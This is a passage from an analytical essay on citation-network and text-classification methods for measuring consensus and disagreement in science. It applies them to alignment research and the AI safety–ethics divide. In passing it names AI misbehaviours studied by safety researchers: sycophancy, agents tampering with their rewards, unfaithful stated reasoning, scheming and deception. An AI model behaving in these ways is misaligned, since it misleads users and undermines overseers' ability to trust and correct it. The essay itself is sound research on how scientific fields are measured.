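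Bruggeman and colleagues are therefore right that hostile citations matter, although moving papers between groups was not the best way to show it. A fall in modularity shows that links between groups have become more important relative to links inside them, which is useful when looking for fragmentation. But the groups may be starting to agree, or they may be starting to argue with each other.

### Rivals or specialists?

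Bruggeman and colleagues' point about specialisation is even better supported, because modularity has changed in other fields for reasons that have little to do with disputes. One example is research on HIV and AIDS. In *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, Adams and Light (2014) analysed all 16,907 articles, letters and notes in the field's two leading interdisciplinary journals up to the end of 2008. They linked papers that shared references, using four-year windows, and found that modularity generally rose over two decades.

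Shwed and Bearman interpret a rise as a sign that consensus is weakening. But researchers developed and introduced antiretroviral therapies during those decades, and nothing in the study suggests that they were coming to disagree about the basic facts of the disease. The three largest groups in the complete network reflected a division of work, matching the journals' own labels for clinical research, basic science, and social and epidemiological research. Some topics, such as vaccine development, became better coordinated across disciplines, while others, such as drug resistance, stayed split.

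Modularity's rise had one interruption, a sharp fall in both journals after they introduced those labels in 1999. Adams and Light attribute the fall mainly to a drop in the number of groups, without a matching drop in the separation between them. Someone who saw only the graph could have mistaken the fall for a sudden increase in agreement.

This shows that modularity can rise because a field is becoming more specialised. It is not a direct test of the 2010 measure, since the links were shared references and the corpus covered a whole field instead of one proposition.

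Modularity can also fall without any dispute ending. In *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026) studied how new fields form. They expected modularity to fall as a field takes shape because separate bodies of knowledge would merge. For each three-year window, they took the outside papers that a field's authors cited and linked any two that appeared in the same reference list.

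Modularity fell in all three fields that Nakajima and colleagues examined. In superstring theory, a branch of theoretical physics, it fell around the time of a well-known breakthrough in the mid-1980s. In the study of networks whose links join three or more things at once, it fell as work from different disciplines merged. In graph representation learning, where machine-learning researchers train systems to describe networks as lists of numbers, it fell gradually and then rose from 2022. Nakajima and colleagues interpret this rise as the field dividing into specialities after its formative period.

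Nakajima and colleagues explain the curve without any dispute. In their account, machine-learning researchers who had been working on similar problems found each other's papers, and later the field became large enough to split up again. If the curve measured consensus, it would mean that these researchers came to agree and then fell out. The study can't rule this out because it didn't measure agreement.

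Missing citations are just as ambiguous, because a division of labour raises modularity in the same way as a fragmented dispute. Shwed and Bearman reduce this problem by limiting each network to one proposition, but papers on one proposition can still cover many specialities, as they do in the smoking network.

### How much judgement the method needs

Shwed and Bearman's strongest point is that it can be hard to tell whether a citation is hostile, and the experts best placed to judge may have a stake in the answer. Their critics' work supports this, since Bruggeman and colleagues had to invent the negative citations in the cancer networks.

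But the 2010 method still requires some judgement. Someone has to choose the proposition and the search words, and a poor choice can bring in a lot of unrelated research. When Adams and Light searched for work on same-sex parents, they also got twin studies that compared siblings of the same sex. In the full collection of 19,430 publications, they found that modularity was high up to the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and was low after that.

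To check whether their result depended on the choice of publications, Adams and Light started again from the works cited in three legal briefs and a consensus statement in the journal *Pediatrics*. They followed citations outwards by one, two and three steps, which gave collections of 523, 1,667 and 2,912 publications. All three showed the same general pattern, but the apparent consensus came later in the collections that stayed closer to the core works.

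A low modularity score also doesn't show which answer researchers have accepted, so Adams and Light read the most cited tenth of the papers from four windows. The papers in the window ending in 1985 had mixed results, many from small samples. By 1990, researchers were trying to separate the effects of a parent's sexuality from those of family break-up, and more of them were finding no difference. The highly cited papers in the windows ending in 2000 and 2010 overwhelmingly supported that conclusion. This reading makes their case persuasive, because low modularity alone would be compatible with consensus on the opposite answer, or with an argument in which everyone cited everyone else.

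Shwed later combined citation methods with a close reading of the scientific texts in his 2015 study of smoking research. He and Bearman seem to have been right that labelling citations takes a lot of work, but their measure probably requires reading too. It can help an analyst decide which years and papers to read. Whether software can label hostile citations easily enough to change this is a separate question.

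### Fewer cores, more words of agreement

A study of physics provides some independent evidence for the idea behind the measure. Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, built networks of concepts instead of papers, linking two concepts if they appeared in the same abstract. They then looked for cores, sets of central concepts with many links to one another and to the more specialised concepts around them. A subfield with several cores has less of a shared foundation than a subfield with one.

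To measure agreement, Kedrick and colleagues compiled a list of 42 words, such as "agree", "compatible" and "support", and counted them in 3,226 physics abstracts that commented on earlier work. After they adjusted for the year, the subfield and the grammatical make-up of the abstracts, fewer cores were associated with more words of agreement. This is roughly what Shwed and Bearman's theory predicts, and the evidence doesn't depend on citation groups.

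The support is modest, though. The estimate was a little over twice its standard error, which narrowly passes the usual test of statistical significance. The words are also an uncertain measure of what physicists think of each other's claims. In the example Kedrick and colleagues give, "excellent agreement" describes how well a computer simulation matches experimental observations. A subfield whose theories are easy to test might produce many such phrases even while its members argued fiercely about something else.

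The long-term trend also makes the number of cores hard to use as a measure of consensus. The number rose by at least 77 per cent in every branch of physics that Kedrick and colleagues examined, mostly through the addition of small cores. This more plausibly reflects a growing number of specialities, as in HIV research, than a large fall in agreement among physicists.

### What would happen in alignment research?

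Graph representation learning is the closest of these cases to alignment, and it suggests one way the measure could mislead there. Researchers who disagree about alignment may still use the same models, datasets and tests. If all six papers in the two triangles also cited a seventh, which introduced the language model that both sides study, the network would have 13 links and its highest possible modularity would fall from about 0.36 to about 0.17. This drop would occur only because the defenders and critics had started using the same model, not because they had changed their minds or even read each other's new work.

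Rapid growth would also lower the corrected score. If the literature on a disputed question grew from 200 papers to 1,200, about as fast as arXiv's artificial intelligence category has grown recently, dividing by the logarithm of the number of papers would cut the score by a quarter even if the modularity stayed the same.

Missing sources could have an even larger effect. If the database leaves out the critics' forum posts, only the defenders' three papers remain. These are all linked to one another, so the highest modularity they can reach is 0, which would be perfect agreement by Shwed and Bearman's reading.

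The score is also unreliable when a dispute has produced few papers. Adams and Light left out the early years of research on same-sex parents because a few papers could make the score swing widely. Many disputes in alignment are young or small enough to have this problem throughout their history. If researchers published 20 papers a year and the typical reference was two years old, each window would have about 40 papers, and one survey that cited all of them could change the result.

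The measure would be more useful for choosing what to read. Nakajima and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of the papers in each window, with repeats allowed, and calculated the modularity of each. If samples that include a paper usually have lower modularity than those that leave it out, that paper probably helps join the groups. An analyst could apply this procedure to a disputed claim in alignment to find the few papers most responsible for bringing two groups together, then read them to see whether their authors accept the other group's results, attack them, or merely use the same model.

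## Can disagreement be read from the sentences that cite other work?

Shwed and Bearman did not label citations as critical or supportive because doing so seemed to require experts in each subject. But an author who cites a paper to dispute it often says so in the same sentence, and software can search millions of citing sentences.

### Signal words and filter words

In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) searched about 145 million sentences that cite other work, taken from nearly 4.8 million papers in Elsevier journals.

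The team looked for two kinds of disagreement. In paper-level disagreement, the author's finding or view is at least partly incompatible with that of the cited paper, as when someone writes that coffee does not cause cancer, contrary to a cited study. In community-level disagreement, the author reports a controversy without taking a side, as when someone writes that researchers still argue about whether coffee causes cancer.

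Lamers and colleagues counted both kinds together, which is reasonable for a survey of all science. To track a single dispute, an analyst would need to separate them. Paper-level sentences show who opposes whom, while community-level sentences show only that some author thinks the question is open. (Authors can go on calling a question controversial long after one side has given up.)

To find these sentences, the team compiled 13 sets of signal words, built around terms such as "contradict", "debate", "refute" and "no consensus". They excluded some phrases that would give false matches, such as "public debate" and the genetics term "consensus sequence". They also compiled four sets of filter words, for studies, ideas, methods and results. Pairing each signal set with each filter set gave 52 queries, which returned a sentence only if it had a signal word and a filter word with no more than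 four words between them. Using each signal set alone gave another 13 queries, for a total of 65.

The team then drew 50 random sentences from the results of each query, except one that had returned only 40. Two of the seven researchers judged each sentence without seeing the text around it or the paper's title. They agreed 85.5 per cent of the time, and both accepted 61.6 per cent of the sentences as real disagreement. Queries with "no consensus" were right 95 per cent of the time on average, while "contrast" on its own was right only 20 per cent.

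Lamers and colleagues kept the 23 queries that were right at least 80 per cent of the time. These returned 455,625 sentences, or 0.31 per cent of the total. The rates by field were:

| Field | Share of citing sentences | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% | 160 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% | 240 |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% | 340 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% | 670 |
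| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% | 1,700 |

The order of the fields stayed the same when the team lowered the threshold to 70 per cent. In another check, as expected, authors disagreed with other people's work 2.4 times as often as with their own.

The 80 per cent bar guarantees that most of the returned sentences are real disagreements, but the team says the queries find only a fraction of all disagreements. Nearly a quarter of review articles contained at least one of the returned sentences, compared with 3.5 per cent of all papers, so a field that publishes many reviews will appear to have more disagreement.

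In mathematics and computer science, the queries return 0.06 per cent of citing sentences, which is too few to follow a single dispute. Papers in the study had about 30 citing sentences each, so 100 papers on the test for lying in language models would have about 3,000. At that rate, the queries would return about two of them.

### Which papers attract criticism

Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, studied one journal, the *Journal of Immunology*, in more detail. They trained software on expert judgements instead of choosing words themselves. Immunologists read 15,000 citations and marked a citation as negative if the citing author reported a failure to replicate the cited result, or a disagreement or inconsistency with earlier results or theory. The software learned which features of the wording went with each label, then labelled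 all 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles the journal published between 1998 and 2007.

The program marked 2.4 per cent of the citations as negative, but 31 per cent of the articles contained at least one negative citation. About 7 per cent of the cited papers received one.

Criticised papers had more citations than the others, and the first criticism usually came within a few years of publication. Researchers probably criticise what they and their colleagues are reading, so a lack of criticism may only mean that a paper has few readers.

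Criticism had little effect on a paper's later citations. Catalini and colleagues compared criticised papers with others of similar age and citation record, and found only a small decline, which appeared eight or more years after the first criticism. The drop looked much sharper when they compared the criticised papers with all the others, but the criticised papers had been unusually popular to begin with. Lamers and colleagues found almost no effect over three years.

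Even formal rebuttals seem to have little effect on how often a paper is cited. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected more than 3,000 published letters criticising particular papers in *Nature*, *Science* and other leading journals. They found no evidence that a letter changed its target's citation record, perhaps because few people noticed the letters, which received only a small fraction of the citations that their targets did. If critics refuted the test for lying, its citation count might well keep rising, and an analyst who took the count as a sign of acceptance would be wrong.

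Catalini and colleagues also found that, in the first five years after publication, criticism was more likely to come from past co-authors and their co-authors than from people with no such connection. This is a problem for co-authorship maps, which separate opponents only if critics avoid writing with the people they criticise. Evidence from another field is less of a problem. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured co-authorship distances for papers from three language-technology conferences in 2025. Authors were on average 3.45 steps from the people whose work they contrasted with their own, 3.43 from those they merely mentioned, and 3.31 from those they cited in support.

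### How well language models label citations

A language model can take a whole passage into account, which a list of signal words cannot. Researchers usually score such classifiers by F1, which combines two measures. For the label "critical", precision (P) is the share of the sentences marked as critical that really are, and recall (R) is the share of the critical sentences that the classifier finds:

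F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect classifier scores 1, or 100 on a percentage scale.

Most of this research uses two test sets, neither of which tests disagreement well. SciCite has about 11,000 citing sentences, labelled as background, method or comparison of results. ACL-ARC has about 2,000 from computational linguistics, with six labels, one of which covers both comparisons and contrasts. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, tried twelve openly available models without special training, and the best reached an F1 of 78 on SciCite and 65 on ACL-ARC. Vodička, Šmíd and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Citation Function Classification*, trained a model for the task and reached a macro F1 of 73 on ACL-ARC. They also released a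 new test set, AC3, which is better for studying disagreement because it has separate labels for criticising and contradicting.

Liu and colleagues labelled citations as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, which is closer to what a map of disputes needs. Their main classifier, a version of Google's Gemini 3, matched the majority of three human readers on 73 per cent of 90 sentences. For contrasting citations, it had a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73. A second model matched the readers on only 60 per cent of the sentences. *LLMs in Citation Intent Classification* (Fogelson, Thompson and Trišović, 2025) also reports striking disagreement among leading models.

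Results can be much worse with more labels. In *Using reasoning for citation context classification*, Larsen and Jurowetzki (2025) had a reasoning model classify 585 biomedical sentences using ten labels, and it agreed with the human label only 51 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches may have been human errors. The human labellers were information technology students, and when Larsen and Jurowetzki looked at 15 of the mismatches, they often preferred the model's answer.

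Citation classifiers are also less accurate in fields they weren't trained on. Duan and Tan (2026), in *Semantically Orthogonal Framework for Citation Classification*, trained a model on computational linguistics and tested it on sentences from 19 fields. Its macro F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.23 with SciCite's labels, but only from 0.65 to 0.56 with a clearer set of labels Duan and Tan designed.

Because criticism is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 citing sentences dispute the cited work. A classifier that finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 160 real disputes and 490 false ones, so about three quarters of its flags will be wrong. It would still save a lot of work, since someone could read 650 sentences instead of 10,000, but the raw count would not be a reliable measure of disagreement.

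The best models at the end of 2026 are stronger than the ones in these tests and probably make fewer mistakes. But people who label citations disagree about what counts as a dispute, and better models can't resolve that. The commercial index scite classifies citations as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023) checked 98 of its labels in medical reviews that cited retracted papers. They judged 17 of the citations to be contrasting, while scite classified none that way.

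Scite's founders objected to the comparison. *Reply to Bakker et al* (Rife, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) explains that scite calls a citation contrasting only if the citing author gives evidence or an argument against the cited claim. Under this rule, an author who calls the 1998 paper linking vaccines to autism "now-discredited" is only mentioning it. In *Authors' Reply to Rife et al* (2025), Bakker and colleagues answer that they tried to follow scite's published definition. They add that a reviewer's decision to include or exclude a study can itself be a judgement of its claims.

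Scite's rule suits readers looking for new evidence, but it hides one of the best signs that a dispute is settled. Once researchers have rejected a claim, they stop presenting evidence against it and dismiss it in a few words. The rule puts these dismissals in the same category as neutral background citations.

### Polite, technical and partial criticism

Liu and colleagues note that scientists usually word criticism politely and cautiously. A critic of the test for lying might write that it "performs well in simple settings, and its value for models trained to deceive remains unclear". A specialist would recognise this as a serious objection, but it contains none of the 13 signals, and a language model could easily misclassify it as a neutral remark about future work.

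The phrase "in contrast" causes the opposite mistake, because authors often use it to describe a difference in method. Someone might write, "In contrast to earlier tests, ours uses the model's internal activity instead of its answers," without implying that the earlier tests fail. Lamers and colleagues added filter words for methods, but "contrast" near one of these words still indicated disagreement only 20 per cent of the time.

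Liu and colleagues call a citation contrasting even if the cited work is only a competing approach or a baseline, meaning an older method that the citing authors try to beat. By this definition, 19 per cent of the citations in their conference papers were contrasting, about 300 times the rate that Lamers and colleagues found in mathematics and computer science. Most of the difference must come from the definitions and methods. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the citing authors introduce a rival way of compressing text and praise its efficiency, then describe its weakness in the next sentence. Context often matters, and Larsen and Jurowetzki's annotators wanted to see neighbouring sentences for 20 per cent of the citations.

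Authors may also reject one part of a paper and rely on another. Duan and Tan's scheme helps by labelling the purpose of a citation separately from the kind of content cited, which may be what the earlier researchers did, what they found, or a resource they produced. If critics run the inventors' code and show that the test for lying fails, the scheme can label one citation as the use of a resource and another as a limitation in a finding. The scheme also made labelling more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between four language models and people on the purpose of a citation was between 0.61 and 0.69, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for ACL-ARC's older labels.

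However, a paper may report several findings, and Duan and Tan's labels don't record which one the critic rejects. An analyst studying one dispute would do better to write down the disputed proposition and note, for each citing sentence, whether the author affirms it, denies it or leaves it open.

### Three real sentences

Liu and colleagues themselves cite an alignment paper on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. They suggest that one of their own results "may be related to" this "well-documented phenomenon". A search for disagreement would correctly exclude this sentence, but it would also miss the most important part, that they call the finding well documented without further discussion. Many such remarks from independent groups would be evidence that a question is settled, so it would be useful to search for words of acceptance too.

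In another sentence, a paper on merging AI models credits recent interpretability research with helping to "validate the hypothesis" that a network's internal representations are combinations of simpler features. The classifier labelled the citation as supporting, which seems right. However, the paper borrows the idea for another purpose. The citation shows that the idea has spread beyond interpretability research, but it doesn't show that most of the people competent to judge the idea agree with it.

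The last sentence comes from a paper about AI agents that work with people, and concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. It begins: "However, studies have pointed out that LLMs fail to achieve functional ToM". It contains none of the signal words, so the queries that Lamers and colleagues used would miss it. The language model labelled it as contrasting, with high confidence. But the authors agree with the study they cite and use it to point out a weakness in other work. If an analyst treated the label as a sign of disagreement, the map would wrongly show the two papers as opposed.

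These examples can't show how common each problem is, and none comes from a paper written mainly to contest a claim about alignment. Before trusting a classifier on such papers, an analyst would need to hand-label a few hundred sentences in which they cite other work and compare the labels with the classifier's.

### Custom, AI writing and forum comments

Researchers in mathematics and computer science may disagree more than the low rate suggests. When Catalini and colleagues checked 2,860 citations by hand in the mathematics section of the journal *PLOS ONE*, they judged 1.7 per cent to be negative, nearly 30 times the rate that Lamers and colleagues found for mathematics and computer science combined. The samples and definitions differ, but a gap this large suggests that the word search misses most of the criticism. The search also covered only journals, while AI researchers publish much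 of their work at conferences.

Fields also differ in how openly they express disagreement. Lamers and colleagues point out that scholars in the humanities often frame an argument as an attack on earlier ones. A machine-learning researcher who thinks a rival approach is a dead end may report only that their own method scores higher. Comparing rates of disagreement over time within one conference is therefore safer than comparing a conference with a philosophy journal.

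Writing habits can change even within one conference. Liu and colleagues removed nearly 64,000 citing sentences from conference papers and had six language models fill the gaps. Of the human authors' citations, 19 per cent were contrasting, compared with only 11 to 17 per cent of the models'. When the original sentence was contrasting, the replacement was also contrasting in only 35 to 51 per cent of cases. GPT-5.1 replaced the sentence on theory of mind with one that cited a different paper and said language models can show such abilities.

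If researchers let AI tools draft their literature reviews, measured disagreement could fall without anyone changing their mind. The size of this effect is uncertain because these models are no longer the newest and most authors presumably edit what a model writes. Giving GPT-5.1 access to web search made almost no difference.

Much of the argument about alignment takes place in forum comments, which a search of citing sentences misses. Lamers and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect disagreement outside citing sentences, such as at conferences or on social media. A comment such as "This doesn't follow, because the model had no reason to lie" objects directly to a specific claim, but it contains no reference and no signal word.

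If a map of the forum recorded which comment answers which, a language model could label the replies. The labels would also capture concessions, such as "You're right, I'll correct the post", which rarely appear in conference papers. The rate of disagreement would probably be much higher than in papers, even if the same people wrote both, because people are invited to object in a comment thread but not in a literature review.

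## What have maps shown about the divide between AI safety and AI ethics?

Researchers have mapped the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics in several ways, which makes it a good test of these methods. Some have looked at who writes with whom, others at how similar the texts are, and others at whether papers in one field discuss the other. The results seem to conflict, since authors mostly write with people in their own field while the two fields' texts grow more alike.

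### What the two sides hold

People in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI systems already cause. Well-known cases include face-analysis software that makes more mistakes on some groups than others, and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field gained momentum when systems in everyday use began to produce visible, documented harms like these. Researchers in the field tend to look for causes in the institutions that build and use a system as well as in the model.

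The safety researchers in this dispute worry that highly capable systems could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. They draw on writers such as Bostrom, who argued that the outcome of building such systems could be either very good or catastrophic, so safety research has to be done first.

These concerns are compatible, and many people have both. The dispute is about how to divide scarce money, talent and public attention between them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the ethics side's main complaint as the distraction argument that a focus on unlikely disasters takes resources away from people AI is harming now, many of them in marginalised communities. Silva and Oduro add that whoever defines "catastrophe" decides whose suffering counts as one. In their view, racism against Black people is already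 catastrophic, but the safety field classes it as "bias".

The safety side replies that extinction would be worse than any of these harms and would make the others irrelevant. Silva and Oduro quote 2023 remarks to this effect by Max Tegmark, cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Roytburg and Miller also describe engineers complaining that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system.

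*Measuring the Machine* (2026) warns that attributing the divide to money and competition alone would be simplistic. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, go further and call the two-sided picture a false binary. An analyst who maps the field by giving every paper one of two labels will get two groups whether or not people's views divide that way.

### Who writes with whom

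Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, remove the papers whose main topic was neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

They used the keywords again to label the papers. A paper that matched only safety keywords was "pure safety", a paper that matched only ethics keywords was "pure ethics", and anything in between was "mixed". They labelled authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers. For the co-authorship network they kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers:

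| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of links join members of the same group, a measure called homophily. They take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on one side.

That is hard to believe, since more than half of the authors in the table are mixed. Roytburg and Miller don't say how they counted mixed authors in the 83.1 per cent, but they probably didn't leave them out. If they had, homophily would have been 100 per cent, because under their definitions a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together. The shared paper would make at least one of them mixed.

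Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer side, because their published figures fit together if every author is on one side or the other. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5 per cent are with another safety author, and the figure for ethics is 68.2 per cent. If 100 links cross between the fields, there must be about 277 links inside safety and 214 inside ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links within a single field, which matches the published 83.1 per cent. "Exclusively" is too strong, because many of the people behind that figure have published work that matches both lists.

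Whether an author counts as mixed also depends a lot on how much they publish. Only 9 per cent of authors with a single paper are mixed, compared with 51 per cent of those with more, because each new paper is another chance to match a keyword from the other list. Some of the keywords are also broad. "Testing" and "validation" count towards safety, and "transparency" and "copyright" count towards ethics, so a paper can be mixed without addressing the dispute at all.

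### How much of the gap would chance produce?

A homophily of 83.1 per cent means little without a null model, so Roytburg and Miller compared it with two. One keeps the network as it is and shuffles the labels among the authors. The other rewires the links at random, like modularity's null model. They report that homophily is significantly higher than under either null model, but they don't give the null models' homophily values.

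The link counts above give the division between safety and ethics a modularity of about 0.33. With 277 links inside safety, 214 inside ethics and 100 between them, safety authors have about 55 per cent of all link ends, so random rewiring would put about 51 per cent of links inside a field. Modularity is the actual share of links inside a field minus that random share. The same calculation gave about 0.07 for the citation network on intelligent design, where the camps disagreed almost completely. Opponents cite each other but seldom write together, so a wide gap on a co-authorship map can't show whether two groups argue constantly or have nothing to argue about.

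Even the 51 per cent is probably too low a baseline, because the authors' labels come from the same papers as the links between them. Suppose someone tosses a coin to mark each paper red or blue, then gives each author the colour of most of their papers. Two authors with three papers each, one of them written together, will have the same colour 62.5 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent if they wrote two together. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this effect from the null model but leaves it in the real network. A fairer baseline would come from shuffling the papers' labels and then working out the authors' labels again.

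Large teams add to the problem, because a paper with 50 authors creates 1,225 links, while a paper with three authors creates three. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, covers 200 hand-picked safety papers and their 1,815 authors. It divides the strength of each link by √(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper, so the 50-author paper counts for about 80 times as much as the three-author paper instead of about 400 times. Roytburg and Miller base their weights on how many papers two people have written together, but don't adjust for how many other people were on them.

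I would still expect some of the gap to remain under a stricter test, because 83 per cent is well above 62.5 or even 75. But people who study kidneys and people who study lungs surely also tend to write with others in their own field, and Roytburg and Miller do not compare safety and ethics with another pair of specialities.

### Bridges and distances

Two of Roytburg and Miller's other results come with published null values:

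| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The same for the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The same for the top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% | not given |

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors sit on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. But when the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled at random among the authors, the figure is still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration arises because a few prolific authors connect the rest of the network, and only about five percentage points are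 related to the two fields.

They also call the connection extremely fragile, because it weakens quickly when they remove the best-connected authors. But it weakens just as quickly in a null model with shuffled labels, and much more quickly in one with rewired links. The share of paths that run through the top 1 per cent falls to zero once 100 authors are removed, but the top 1 per cent is only about 46 of the 4,564 authors, and the share also falls to zero in both null models.

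The result on distance is better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. However, the rate is 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety authors and only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety author than of another random ethics author. This looks more like one fairly dense field and one sparse one than two closed camps.

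The expected value of 21.5 per cent is also puzzlingly high. Shuffling labels among the pure authors alone should give about 18.6 per cent, the average of the three rates weighted by the number of pairs. The higher figure suggests that the shuffle included mixed authors, who have usually published more and so have more connections. If so, much of the shortfall arises because pure authors are less well connected in general, and the divide accounts for closer to two percentage points than five. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average within-field pair is no longer statistically significant.

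### Which safety researchers?

The safety category in this map is also much broader than the safety side of the dispute. Silva and Oduro, whose classification of conference papers came up earlier, found 4,317 of the papers Roytburg and Miller had mapped in their own collection and compared the labels. Under Silva and Oduro's definitions, 81.1 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics kept that label, but only 27.3 per cent of those labelled safety did. Silva and Oduro classed another 31.0 per cent of the safety papers as work on reliability, 32.1 per cent as general machine learning, and the rest as ethics.

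Roytburg and Miller count robustness and the measurement of uncertainty as safety, while Silva and Oduro reserve the word for research on highly capable systems. Both uses are acceptable, but someone who helps a vision system work in fog may have no opinion on whether extinction deserves more attention than discrimination. The 83.1 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects the separation between ethics researchers and technical researchers in general.

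Under the narrower definition, the two fields also publish in different places. Silva and Oduro found 97.1 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers at the main machine-learning and language-technology conferences, and the other 63 at the three ethics conferences. About two thirds of ethics papers were at the main conferences. Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 11 per cent of safety abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this follows from the definitions, which class most work on social bias as ethics.

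Their counts also allow a rough check of the distraction argument. Ethics grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent of all accepted papers, even as safety grew from almost nothing and overtook it. At the main conferences alone, however, safety was well ahead in 2025, with 6.4 per cent of papers against 4.2 per cent for ethics.

This doesn't refute the argument, which is mainly about money and politics, and ethics might have grown faster if safety had not taken off. But it does complicate the picture of attention going to far-off disasters. Interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour from models, and alignment training make up 72 per cent of the safety papers. Only 28 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or controlling systems that might resist. (Some interpretability researchers are motivated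 by catastrophic risk, and a good deal of work on these subjects appears in company reports that Silva and Oduro did not collect.)

### Texts that grow more alike

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, compares the topics of AI safety and AI ethics papers. Its ethics papers are all 1,775 from the proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh expanded the collection they had made for *AI Safety for Everyone* to 1,780 papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. They also included preprints.

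They explored the texts with topic models and term maps, then listed the risks and remedies that each field studies. One of them read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories from its own field's list. The same person then repeated this using both lists, which shows when a paper from one field deals with a problem from the other.

AI safety and AI ethics overlap more than their reputations suggest. Researchers in both fields study systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented training data, and malicious use, but they often have different goals. Ethics researchers want explanations that help people challenge a decision or hold a company responsible after a failure, while safety researchers hope to understand a system well enough to prevent the failure.

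Other concerns belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers cover surveillance at work, environmental costs, and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions, and the research often involves the people affected. Safety papers cover agents that tamper with their own rewards, systems that improve themselves, and models whose stated reasoning doesn't match what they do.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh turned each abstract into an embedding and calculated the average cosine similarity between safety and ethics papers from the same year. This similarity has risen over time, mostly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper. Ethics papers have not moved towards safety in the same way.

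The simplest explanation is that both fields now study the same systems. In 2018, an ethics paper might have been about software that predicts reoffending, and a safety paper about a simulated robot in a maze. Today both could be about what a chatbot refuses to answer, and they would share words like "prompt", "refusal" and "harmful".

### The effect of AI writing tools

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh caution that part of the recent rise may come from AI writing tools, which could be making the style of scientific papers more uniform. There is good evidence that scientific prose is changing. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that every discipline turned sharply towards more complex words and simpler sentences in 2024. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) covers more than 600,000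 abstracts and reports that several features of their prose began to change at a different rate or in a different direction after 2022, though causes other than AI tools may have contributed.

Other studies suggest that this change makes authors more alike, which a change shared by all of them wouldn't necessarily do. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who wrote essays or stories with a language model's help produced work more similar to other people's. It also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI tools made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same.

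AI editing can raise the similarity score between two abstracts without bringing their subjects closer. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, for how much an abstract is about discrimination, how much it is about loss of control, and how far it has the smooth, generic tone of AI-edited prose. An ethics abstract might be (4, 0, 1) and a safety abstract (0, 4, 1), with a cosine similarity of 1/17, or about 0.06. If both authors start using the same writing tool and the last number rises to 3 in each abstract, the similarity rises to 9/25, or 0.36, even though the subjects haven't changed.

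Writing tools can't explain any rise in similarity before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and nobody has measured how much of the later rise they account for in these two fields. Researchers could test this by adding a third set of abstracts on an unrelated subject, such as astronomy. Style is probably the cause if safety and ethics papers have grown more like astronomy papers as fast as they have grown more like each other. If they have grown more similar only to each other, the cause is probably subject matter.

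### Apart and alike at the same time

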